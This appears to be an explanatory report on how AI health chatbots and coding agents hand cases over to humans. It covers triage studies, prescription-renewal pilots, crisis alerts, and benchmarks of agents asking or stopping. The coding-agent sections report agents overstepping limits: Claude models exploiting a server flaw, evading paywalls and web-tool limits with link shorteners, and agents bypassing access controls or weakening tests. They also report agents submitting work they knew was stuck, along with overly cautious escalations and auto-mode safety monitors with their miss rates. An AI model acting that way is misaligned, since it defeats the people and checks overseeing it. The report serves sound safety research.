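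Comments from friends or relatives also affected the advice in borderline cases, but had no significant effect in clear ones. Some comments were falsely reassuring, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious, and others were falsely alarming. In borderline cases, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% of those without. Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the shifts that followed a comment stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

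The crisis banner, which links to the American 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, was more erratic. For a 27-year-old with suicidal thoughts who had considered a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the description gave only symptoms, but in none when the description also included normal test results. Across seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, only 4 of the 14 versions ever triggered it. The banner appeared more reliably for a patient who had not thought of a method than for those who had, even though patients who have thought of a method are at higher risk. Changing the triage threshold would probably not fix this, because the banner seems to work separately from the triage advice.

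### How much the answer format matters

Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters, even where it would normally have asked a question first. In March 2026, the health informatics researchers David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera replied that this format, not the models' ability, drove the failures. The current version of their paper, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), adds a second experiment and makes the narrower claim in its title.

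Their first experiment gave an asthma case to five models, 25 times with lettered answer choices and 25 times with free-text answers. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of the 25 lettered runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none, but all three recommended it in every free-text run. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. All five models also handled ketoacidosis correctly in every run. But language models had written these cases under a physician's direction, and the ketoacidosis patient was much sicker than the one in the original study.

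The second experiment used the original 60 descriptions with six models, and this time free text made the results worse. These are the under-triage rates for the four emergency descriptions:

| How the case was worded | Letter answer | Free-text answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | 21% | 50% |

Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was categorised as advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, but the texts themselves were more urgent. The models typically told the asthma patient to be seen within hours, at an urgent care centre or an emergency department. They told the ketoacidosis patient to check glucose and ketones at once, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. Two language models acting as judges had to reduce each plan to a single letter. Across all 60 descriptions,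 60% of the free-text answers made escalation depend on something the patient had yet to check or report. A test with only one message can't show what the model would advise after the patient's reply.

The scale has no level between "now" and "within 24 to 48 hours", which is part of the problem. Xiao and colleagues used a five-level scale that included same-day assessment, which would have suited these answers better. A builder who uses the four-level scale in a product gives patients the same poor choice.

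The reply also has limits. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. The models generated new answers for each format, so the experiment can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. The two judges disagreed on 11.5% of the answers to the rewritten cases, and only one physician checked a small sample of their work. One original finding also appeared in every format. When the asthma description contained only symptoms, the models recommended emergency care in at most a third of runs.

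Whether that counts as failure again depends on the reference standard. Three physicians in the original study classed the asthma case as an emergency, but the physician who checked answers for the reply considered same-day care appropriate. If both levels are acceptable, the asthma responses no longer count as misses, and the original study has 5 under-triaged responses out of 32, all about ketoacidosis.

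Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published an answer to the reply, but reviewers had raised two of the same objections before publication. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), the researchers defend the forced choice because it gives reproducible results. They also argue that real users, whose messages are less complete, would probably get worse advice. They concede that the emergency sample is small but maintain that the failures are unambiguous. One reviewer countered that variations which barely change the answers do not amount to 960 separate tests. This seriously weakens the 52% figure, because 64 responses about two patients carry much less information than responses about 64 patients.

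Results depend on the system tested as well as the format. Weilnhammer and colleagues cite a study that ran the same cases through OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies overall, with a rate of 25% when it was given only symptoms and zero when it was given test results.

### From written cases to real patients

Written cases let researchers repeat a test exactly and include dangers that are rare in practice, but they can also produce extreme results. *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) tested OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini on six urgent scenarios in Japanese, including a sudden severe headache and swollen lips with throat discomfort. The model's main recommendation was too weak in 99.7% to 100% of outputs, depending on the settings, but it made no such errors in mild and intermediate cases. These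 rates are weak evidence about current medical chatbots, because the model is old and Harada had told it to behave as a layperson rather than a clinician.

Two of Harada's observations are still useful for test design. Many outputs recommended self-care but also told the patient to act immediately, so a test that checked only for urgent language would have passed them. Less random settings raised agreement between the model's runs on urgent cases from about 0.45 to over 0.9, but did not make the advice safer.

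Newer models do much better on urgent questions, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Xiao and colleagues ran their test in July 2026 and had physicians score the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of the 50 high-risk questions (8%), but with so few questions the true rate could be considerably lower or higher. When the researchers repeated each question in a new conversation, ChatGPT-5.5 gave consistent clinical advice for 94% of questions and Grok 4.1 for 85%.

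Hospital records give a more realistic mix of patients. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti et al., 2026) compared seven models' urgency ratings with those of physicians, using the records of 39,375 patients at a Greek emergency department. On a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the best model, DeepSeek v3.1, scored 0.47, and GPT-5 in its Instant mode scored 0.18. The models tended to over-triage.

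Some models that tended to over-triage still missed patients who needed a hospital bed. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians admitted. Qwen 3 identified about 79%, but it also recommended admitting about 43% of the patients whom physicians did not admit. These models received hospital staff's notes, often with vital signs, on people who had already decided to come to hospital, whereas a chatbot used at home gets only what the patient thinks to type.

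Nurses also make triage errors, and a fair judgement of an AI tool has to account for them. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared nurses and two chatbots with specialist physicians who assessed the same 1,505 children within about half an hour of their arrival at a paediatric emergency department in Istanbul.

| | Nurses | ChatGPT 4o | Grok 3 |
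|---|---|---|---|
| Same level as the physician | 53.1% | 76.1% | 47.0% |
| Under-triaged, all children | 34.5% | 14.8% | 16.6% |
| Over-triaged, all children | 12.4% | 9.1% | 36.3% |
| Critical cases recognised | 48 of 129 | 107 of 129 | 126 of 129 |

Grok 3 missed 3 critical children and ChatGPT 4o missed 22, but Grok 3 also over-triaged 410 more children, or about 22 for each additional critical case it identified. Grok 3's overall under-triage rate was slightly higher, so a team that chose between the models on that rate alone would pick ChatGPT 4o, even though it missed more critical children.

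The nurses' results come from one hospital over one month, and nobody checked how often the physicians agreed with each other. The chatbots also had vital signs measured by staff, which a parent at home usually lacks. Even so, a nurse's judgement is an unreliable standard for other studies. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) cites a study of eTriage, a digital self-triage system, at two British emergency departments. Compared with nurses, eTriage under-triaged 10.1% of patients and over-triaged 59.2%. If those nurses under-triaged as often as the ones in Istanbul, some of the apparent over-triage was correct.

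This research does not show how safe a chatbot is for people at home. The four studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed did not follow patients over time to measure harm, and none tested a language model. Until someone measures harm to chatbot users over time, builders have to choose a threshold using written cases and hospital records, then check it on their own users.

A builder can also set a far more cautious threshold if doubtful cases are referred to a nurse by phone rather than sent to hospital, because a call costs much less than a visit. Brown tested NHS 111 Online, the English health service's rule-based symptom checker, on ten written cases. It recommended a call with a nurse for a patient with acute glaucoma, who needed an emergency department. Brown counted this as under-triage, but the nurse could still send the patient there. The benefit depends on how quickly the nurse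 calls and how well the nurse recognises an emergency. The nurses in Istanbul recognised 37% of the critical cases, even though they saw the children in person.

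## Getting patients and people in crisis to someone who can act

When a chatbot advises a patient to go to an emergency department, the patient has to handle the whole handoff alone. Routes that ask less of the patient need more staff and often intrude more on privacy. The table orders the routes by how much they leave to the patient, not by trial results.

| Route | What the patient still has to do | Typical weakness |
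|---|---|---|
| Advice to seek care | Believe it, choose a service and get there | Nobody notices if the patient stays at home |
| A displayed phone number | Call and explain the problem again | The number may be wrong or the line busy |
| A booked call-back or appointment | Answer or attend | The slot may come too late |
| A live transfer to a nurse or crisis line | Stay on the line | Someone must be free at that moment |
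| Staff contact the patient or someone close to them | Nothing at first | A false alarm exposes private information |

### How often people act on advice

The American study, by Judson and colleagues, examined a COVID-19 self-triage tool. Its reported figure of 53% for patients who were advised to go to the emergency department but stayed away is doubtful. Alamoudi and colleagues also report that the tool gave emergency advice to about 24% of the people who didn't go. The confidence interval around that 24% implies that roughly 640 people didn't go, so about 150 would have stayed away despite the advice. Only 14 of the people who did go had received it, so over 90% of those advised to go would have stayed away. The reported figures may cover different groups of patients or count visits differently, so neither 53% nor 90% is a reliable estimate of how many people ignore good advice.

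A randomised trial gives better evidence about an earlier step, when patients decide what kind of care to seek. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios to treat as their own. Participants chose among five options, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

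Given the full scenarios directly, the models chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average and named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time and named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time. They did about as well as the control group at choosing a course of action but worse at naming conditions. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

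Information was lost in both directions between users and models. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only 7 of those 16 users added more later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In one conversation, a model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and recommended Australia's emergency number.

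All three models are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also not ill, and real pain might make people more careful or more frightened. But even with a better model, a person still has to recognise the right advice and act on it. Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. A team therefore needs to test its escalation path with real people before launch. After launch, it can contact patients who received urgent advice and ask whether they reached care.

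### Booking a doctor who can decide

Patients don't have to find care themselves if a tool lets them book it. *Patient Experience and Feedback* describes how the University of California, San Francisco built booking into a COVID-19 symptom checker. When a patient's answers made it appropriate, the tool showed available appointments, and the patient could book a test, a video visit or an in-person visit without leaving it.

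In Utah, the company Doctronic is testing an AI system that renews existing prescriptions and passes exceptions to a physician licensed in the state, who has the authority to decide on the renewal. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the system to listed medicines and excludes controlled substances. The system must escalate a case that falls outside clinical guidelines, is medically complex or contains conflicting information, such as a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send a renewal back, which provides a check when the AI fails to detect a problem.

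If the AI can't confirm a patient's identity or read the prescription details, it gives them only an email address for technical support. A patient with a smudged label who has run out of blood-pressure tablets needs a clinician or pharmacist instead. The agreement promises "immediate physician attention" for urgent cases, but the only time its benchmarks measure is how long a renewal request takes to reach the pharmacy. Anyone copying the design should set a limit, in minutes, on how long urgent patients wait for a physician, and measure those waits.

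Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Telehealth appointments with a human were arranged for escalated cases, according to the state data sheet quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026). Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious, which is about 9% of all requests.

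Missed escalations are harder to count. The first physician to review a renewal the AI recommended agreed with it 91% of the time. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and counting agreement from either physician raises the rate to 97%. Because the second physician saw only the disputed cases, this step could raise the rate but not lower it. Depending on which rate is used, the AI should arguably have escalated another 2% to 7% of all requests.

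The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone can't show that the tool is safe to use independently, partly because a refill request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition. The review method strengthens this objection, because physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered and could miss a symptom the AI hadn't asked about. Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

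In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a physician still approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Under the agreement, this protection covers only the first 250 patients. In the second phase, which covers the next 1,000, physicians review each renewal only afterwards, and later they check 5% to 10% a month. From the second phase on, if a patient shouldn't get the medicine, a physician can step in beforehand only if the AI, the pharmacist or the patient raises a concern. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months.

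*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026, Utah also had pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion's system renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires it to pass a patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks. Physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions before it can move to the next phase. But 250 renewal requests might include no suicidal patients, so Legion could meet this target without anyone learning whether the system detects suicidality, its most important trigger for a handoff. Staged cases would test this directly.

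### Having a physician watch or review the chat

Google tested much closer supervision with AMIE, a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. A physician watched each chat live by screen sharing and had to step in if someone was at risk of harm, if the chat seriously distressed the patient, if it could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop.

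Physicians never had to stop a chat, but they spoke up in three. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE about the date of an operation. With no stops in 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also at lower risk than the general public, because clinic staff had screened out emergencies and the study excluded mental health complaints. Even so, two people who started a chat turned out to want to discuss excluded topics, one a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem. A service that relies on patients' stated reasons for a visit will sometimes admit people it was not designed for, so it needs an escalation route for them too.

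Of the 100 patients, 98 kept their appointments. This is encouraging for handoffs through booked appointments, but these patients had booked before they used AMIE. An appointment also didn't guarantee that the clinician knew what the patient had told AMIE. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians reported having no chance to read the transcript or summary beforehand.

Live supervision takes up a physician for the whole chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests a version called g-AMIE, whose work a physician reviews after the chat. It takes the patient's history but must not give a diagnosis or a treatment plan. It then drafts a note and a message to the patient, and the physician can edit and send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, the physician's review took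 about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

The review did not guarantee good care. Independent physicians rated the reviewing physician's decision favourably in only half of g-AMIE's cases. Edits improved the diagnoses in about 7% of cases and made them worse in 22%. Reviewers also often had to add a recommendation to escalate the patient's care. g-AMIE asked about only 64% of the danger signs the researchers had listed, though both comparison groups of clinicians asked about fewer. A physician may not read the note until much later, so a patient who reports a danger sign during the chat needs a faster route, such as a live call.

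### Alerting someone close to the user

A person in a suicidal crisis may be unable or unwilling to call a helpline, so displaying a number, as ChatGPT Health's crisis banner does, won't get help to everyone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user nominate another adult to be alerted. The nominee has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may alert this contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the situation, and OpenAI aims to complete the review in under an hour. If the staff also see a serious risk, the contact gets a short email, text message or app notification.

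Parents can get similar alerts about a teenager whose account is linked to theirs. Under a 2024 agreement with Utah, ElizaChat, a wellness app for teenagers, also has to escalate severe cases to trusted adults, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*.

In OpenAI's design, the reviewer knows about the conversation but only decides whether to send the alert. The contact can phone or visit, but learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way. On its help page, OpenAI asks the contact to check in and says they are not solely responsible for the person's safety. This is fair to a friend or relative, but it means the alert alone doesn't complete a handoff. The contact may be asleep, and users can nominate only one person. A safer design would ask the contact to confirm they have seen the alert, and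 try someone else if they don't reply. The helpline and emergency number would still be necessary, because someone in immediate danger may not have an hour to wait.

Human review matters because serious crises are rare, so even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a million people have turned on alerts and 500 of them are in serious danger in a given week. The detector catches 90% of the people in danger and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. Reviewers then approve 95% of the real cases and 5% of the false alarms.

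| | People in danger | False alarms | Share of flags or alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 450 | about 5,000 | 8% |
| Alert sent after review | about 428 | about 250 | 63% |

In this example, review prevents about 4,750 mistaken alerts but misses about 22 people in danger, on top of the 50 the detector missed. Staff also read private conversations of about 5,000 people who were not in danger. OpenAI's announcement gives no rates for false alarms or missed crises, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the real tradeoff is better or worse than in this example. The feature can't alert anyone about users who never turned it on, including people who have nobody to nominate.

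A mistaken alert can damage a relationship or reveal something the user had told nobody else. OpenAI limits this harm by leaving the transcript out of the alert and letting adults choose who receives it. A teenager may have less choice, and a parent may be part of the problem. Telling users before an alert goes out respects their wishes and gives them a chance to contact the person themselves. But it may also teach some users to hide suicidal thoughts from the chatbot, which would lead to more missed crises.

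Calling emergency services can bring help to someone who has stopped responding, but it may also bring police, whom the person didn't want and may fear. OpenAI's help page advises trusted contacts to call emergency services if they are worried about someone's immediate safety. A user who chooses a trusted contact may therefore still get a police visit, but someone who knows them can try to reach them first. A service should call emergency services itself only when the danger is immediate and it can't reach the person any other way.

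Staff can contact a patient only if they know who the patient is. Doctronic's free health chatbot is anonymous by default, which may encourage people to be honest but gives staff no way to call them back. The Brazilian app in *Patient Navigation Behavior in a Symptom-Based Self-Triage Mobile App* typically requires users to log in before triage and links the session to their medical record. An anonymous service could instead ask for a phone number when a danger sign first appears and explain who will call and how soon. People who refuse should still get the emergency number and the option of a live transfer.

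## Getting coding agents to ask, stop and hand over

A coding agent may need a developer for three reasons. The request may be unclear. The agent may hit an obstacle that only outside help can remove, such as a folder it doesn't have permission to change. Or its next action may be risky enough to need approval.

| Decision | What the agent lacks | What happens if it carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | A fact or preference that only a person can supply | It builds the wrong thing |
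| Stop and hand over | Access or a repair that only someone else can provide | It wastes effort or tries to get round the block |
| Seek approval | Permission for a particular action | It may do permanent damage |

A single setting for how often a coding agent interrupts its user can't cover asking, stopping and handing over. An agent that asks permission before every command may still guess what the user meant, and one that asks good questions may still spend hours trying to write to a locked folder.

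### Asking about an unclear request

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents ask for information they need. The researchers took tasks that strong models could usually solve and hid some of the necessary information. The benchmark, built at Scale AI, has 150 software changes and 150 questions to answer from a database. Each task has three to five hidden gaps, for a total of 1,131. A fact is missing in 42% of the gaps, the request is ambiguous in 36%, and two instructions contradict each other in 22%. For example, one database question is about "quick pit stops" but doesn't give the number of seconds that counts as quick.

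The agent can't find the missing facts in the files, but it can call a tool named ask_human. A language model plays the human. It supplies a missing fact if the question targets one, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The researchers kept a task only if models almost never solved it without the tool.

These are the shares of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts:

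| Model | Database, full information | Database, must ask | Software, full information | Software, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

Part of the drop comes from the scoring. An agent has to resolve every gap to solve a task, so it can ask about most of what it needs and still fail most of its tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four 14% of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual score of 39.3%.

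Trinh and colleagues score the questions themselves with a measure called Ask-F1. It combines precision *P*, the share of questions that target a real gap, with recall *R*, the share of gaps that the questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If an agent asks 50 questions about a task with five gaps and resolves four of the gaps, its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. A plain average would be 44%, which would reward the agent for asking too many questions.

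Ask-F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a particular team. On a task with four gaps, an agent that asks eight questions and resolves all four gaps scores 67%, and so does an agent that asks two good questions and leaves two gaps open. The first agent makes someone answer four unnecessary questions, while the second will deliver the wrong result. A team choosing a model should therefore look at precision and recall separately and weigh them by how much time questions take and how much damage mistakes do.

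The models also failed in different ways. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps, although more than half of its questions were on target. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59% of the gaps, but nearly two thirds of its questions were off target. In 45% of one class of Claude Opus 4.6's failures, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Better detection of uncertainty would help little in those cases, because the model had already stated the problem.

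Coding agents need a way to ask questions during the work as well as before it starts. Trinh and colleagues tested asking only at the start on the database tasks, by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the request and the ask_human tool but no access to the database. The share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Most gaps became visible only when the agent looked at the data, but contradictions were often plain from the request, so an opening round of questions is still worth having to catch them.

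Training can make agents better at asking questions. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a bonus for the share of gaps found. Leaving the bonus aside, asking a question raises the expected reward when it has more than a 25% chance of finding a gap. A team whose developers are hard to reach would want a heavier penalty. Precision and recall both rose on new tasks, and a model trained only on database tasks also asked better questions about software. The size of the gain is uncertain because there were only 30 test tasks of each kind.

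Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, the public ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. The ranking doesn't label the score, but it is probably the percentage of tasks solved when the agent has to ask. Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.3 there, but its two results in the paper average about 24%, so only comparisons within the ranking are safe. Within it, the leading models solve about twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6. They still fail at least one in five, and the score doesn't separate a failure to ask from a failure to write correct code.

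Unlike a real colleague, the simulated one also always answers immediately and correctly. An agent that does well with it may do worse with a person who takes a day to answer or only half remembers the project.

### Stopping when the work can't continue

An agent can also get stuck on a clear request. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 102 solvable repair tasks in Python software and broke the environment around them. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, has twelve kinds of fault. Six are persistent barriers that only someone else can remove, such as source code that the agent can read but not change. Three prevent testing but leave room for a useful edit, and two clear up if the agent tries again. In the last kind, the bug described in the request is already gone.

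For each fault, the researchers defined the evidence that would be enough to establish it. For example, a refused edit and a check of who owns the file are enough to show that the code is locked, but one refused edit isn't. They could then identify the step in each run after which the agent had grounds to stop, and count what it did with the rest of its 80-step budget.

Across 19,371 runs with eight models, agents rarely lacked evidence. When they faced a persistent barrier and had no special escalation tool, they gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, on average within eight steps. Yet 33.5% of the runs exhausted their budget.

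Chen and colleagues then added a tool called escalate_to_human and instructed the agent to use it for persistent problems it couldn't fix. They compared runs of the same model on the same task and fault, with and without the tool. The figures below cover pairs in which both runs had gathered enough evidence, so the first figure differs slightly from the 33.5% above.

| After the agent had enough evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
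|---|---|---|
| Exhausted its budget | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Stopped within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Average number of further tool calls | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Made at least one unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Even without the tool, the agents could stop by submitting their work marked as unverified. The tool gave them a specific way to request help, and its instructions presented asking for help as an acceptable result. The experiment doesn't show which of these mattered more, but both are easy to add. Even with them, more than half of the runs went on for over ten steps after the agent had grounds to stop.

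The unsafe requests included attempts to bypass access controls and changes that weakened the project's tests. On the persistent barriers, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. Stopping promptly therefore gives an agent fewer chances to do harm, as well as saving computing time.

The tool's effect depended on the model. With the tool, the share of Kimi K2.5's blocked runs that exhausted the budget fell by 73 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol never exhausted its budget, with or without the tool, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in at least 40% of blocked runs without it. Yet these last two models score similarly on HiL-Bench, at 32.3 and 35.3, so a model's score on a test of asking is a poor guide to whether it will stop.

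Qwen3-Coder 30B mostly ignored the tool, filing a ticket in only 19.7% of blocked runs. For this model, Chen and colleagues added a monitor to the software that runs the agent. The monitor used fixed rules to detect certain combinations of errors, then prompted the agent to review what it could still do and offered a partly completed ticket. In a test on 102 other tasks, a script removed the barrier whenever the agent escalated. Escalations rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The model's success on tasks with no fault barely changed.

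In both versions, about half as many runs ended in a repair as in an escalation. The model also solved about half of the tasks that had no fault, so once someone had removed the barrier, it did roughly as well as if the barrier had never existed. Most of the remaining loss came from the 57% of blocked runs in which it still didn't ask for help.

Giving an agent an easy way to hand over can also make it give up too soon. In ten runs with the tool, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent escalated a fault that would have cleared after two failed calls, and it left no repair in place. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A simple remedy is to have the surrounding software retry temporary errors a few times before it accepts a ticket.

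GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as judge, found that 74.1% of 3,149 tickets gave the recipient enough to act on. Nearly all named the problem and the help required, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified. A ticket form with required fields for saved changes, unfinished work and test results would address this. Terra rated its own tickets highest. It didn't see which model had written each ticket, but it may have favoured its own style. This is less of a concern for the finding about incomplete progress reports, because that finding covers tickets from all the models together.

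### Working around a restriction

Agents have also pushed past restrictions outside benchmarks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models: submitting a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, getting round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits in their own web tool. Some cases involved websites of American government agencies. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact and has notified the agencies. The company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

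The agent should have asked for approval before sending the form. In the other cases it should have stopped, because it had reached a limit that someone else had set. Asking and stopping need different safeguards. An approval step on web forms would not have prevented the use of link shorteners, since fetching a web page looks like a routine action.

Part of the difficulty is that an agent can mistake a deliberate restriction for a temporary fault, because both arrive as error messages. The right response to a fault is often to try another way. Tool developers can make the difference clear with a message such as "You are not permitted to fetch this page; ask the project owner for access", which gives the agent a reason to stop and someone to ask. A message like "request failed" may prompt it to try again. The limit still needs to be enforced outside the model, because an agent may ignore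 even a clear message.

Cutting off web access is blunt but effective for a test. Companies whose agents need the web have to choose which actions the agents may take alone, and most have started by asking the user to approve the agents' actions.

### What happens when people approve everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before every file change and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Users accepted 93% of the prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Nearly all commands are harmless and should be approved, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless.

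In an experiment reported in the same article, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second model checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that it let through, compared with about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the software's. Requiring both checks would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but would have meant a prompt for every command.

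Anthropic was arguing for a new default, and the testers had no project of their own at stake. A developer whose company depends on the database might read more carefully. But low stakes don't easily explain the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start. Some of the decline may come from differences between the testers who encountered the dangerous command early and those who encountered it late.

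Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the protection off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. By contrast, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so this rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it does suggest that people engage with decisions that come up rarely and cover something they care about.

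Experienced users tend to move from approving actions to watching the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or a correction. Interruption works well when a wrong approach develops over several minutes, but it doesn't help against a single destructive command like the one at PocketOS.

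Claude Code also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to request credentials or access (12%) or approval (11%). These figures don't measure whether it asks at the right moments, and Anthropic notes that some of the questions may be unnecessary. Claude itself classified the sessions, which adds some error.

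### Letting software do the routine checking

Since people miss so much, it makes sense to have software examine most actions and leave the rest to a person. Auto mode allows two kinds of action without a check: those that only read files, and edits inside the project that version control can reverse. A fast filter screens all other actions and errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check reviews whatever the filter flags. In an early test on 10,000 real actions, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless ones, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%.

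The second check also let more dangerous actions through. The complete system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the system had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

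The independent developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the later experiment. He worries more about prompt injection, where someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems.

When auto mode blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer route without trying to evade the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it escalates to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. These thresholds spare people from reviewing every false alarm. But three blocks in a row could be three attempts to get around the same restriction, so for a serious category, such as sending data outside the company, a builder might prefer to alert someone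 at the first block.

### Which actions need approval

How much human attention an action deserves depends on whether someone can undo it in time and how far its effects reach. Anthropic's rules for auto mode use both criteria.

| Who the action affects | Someone can undo it in time | Nobody can undo it in time |
|---|---|---|
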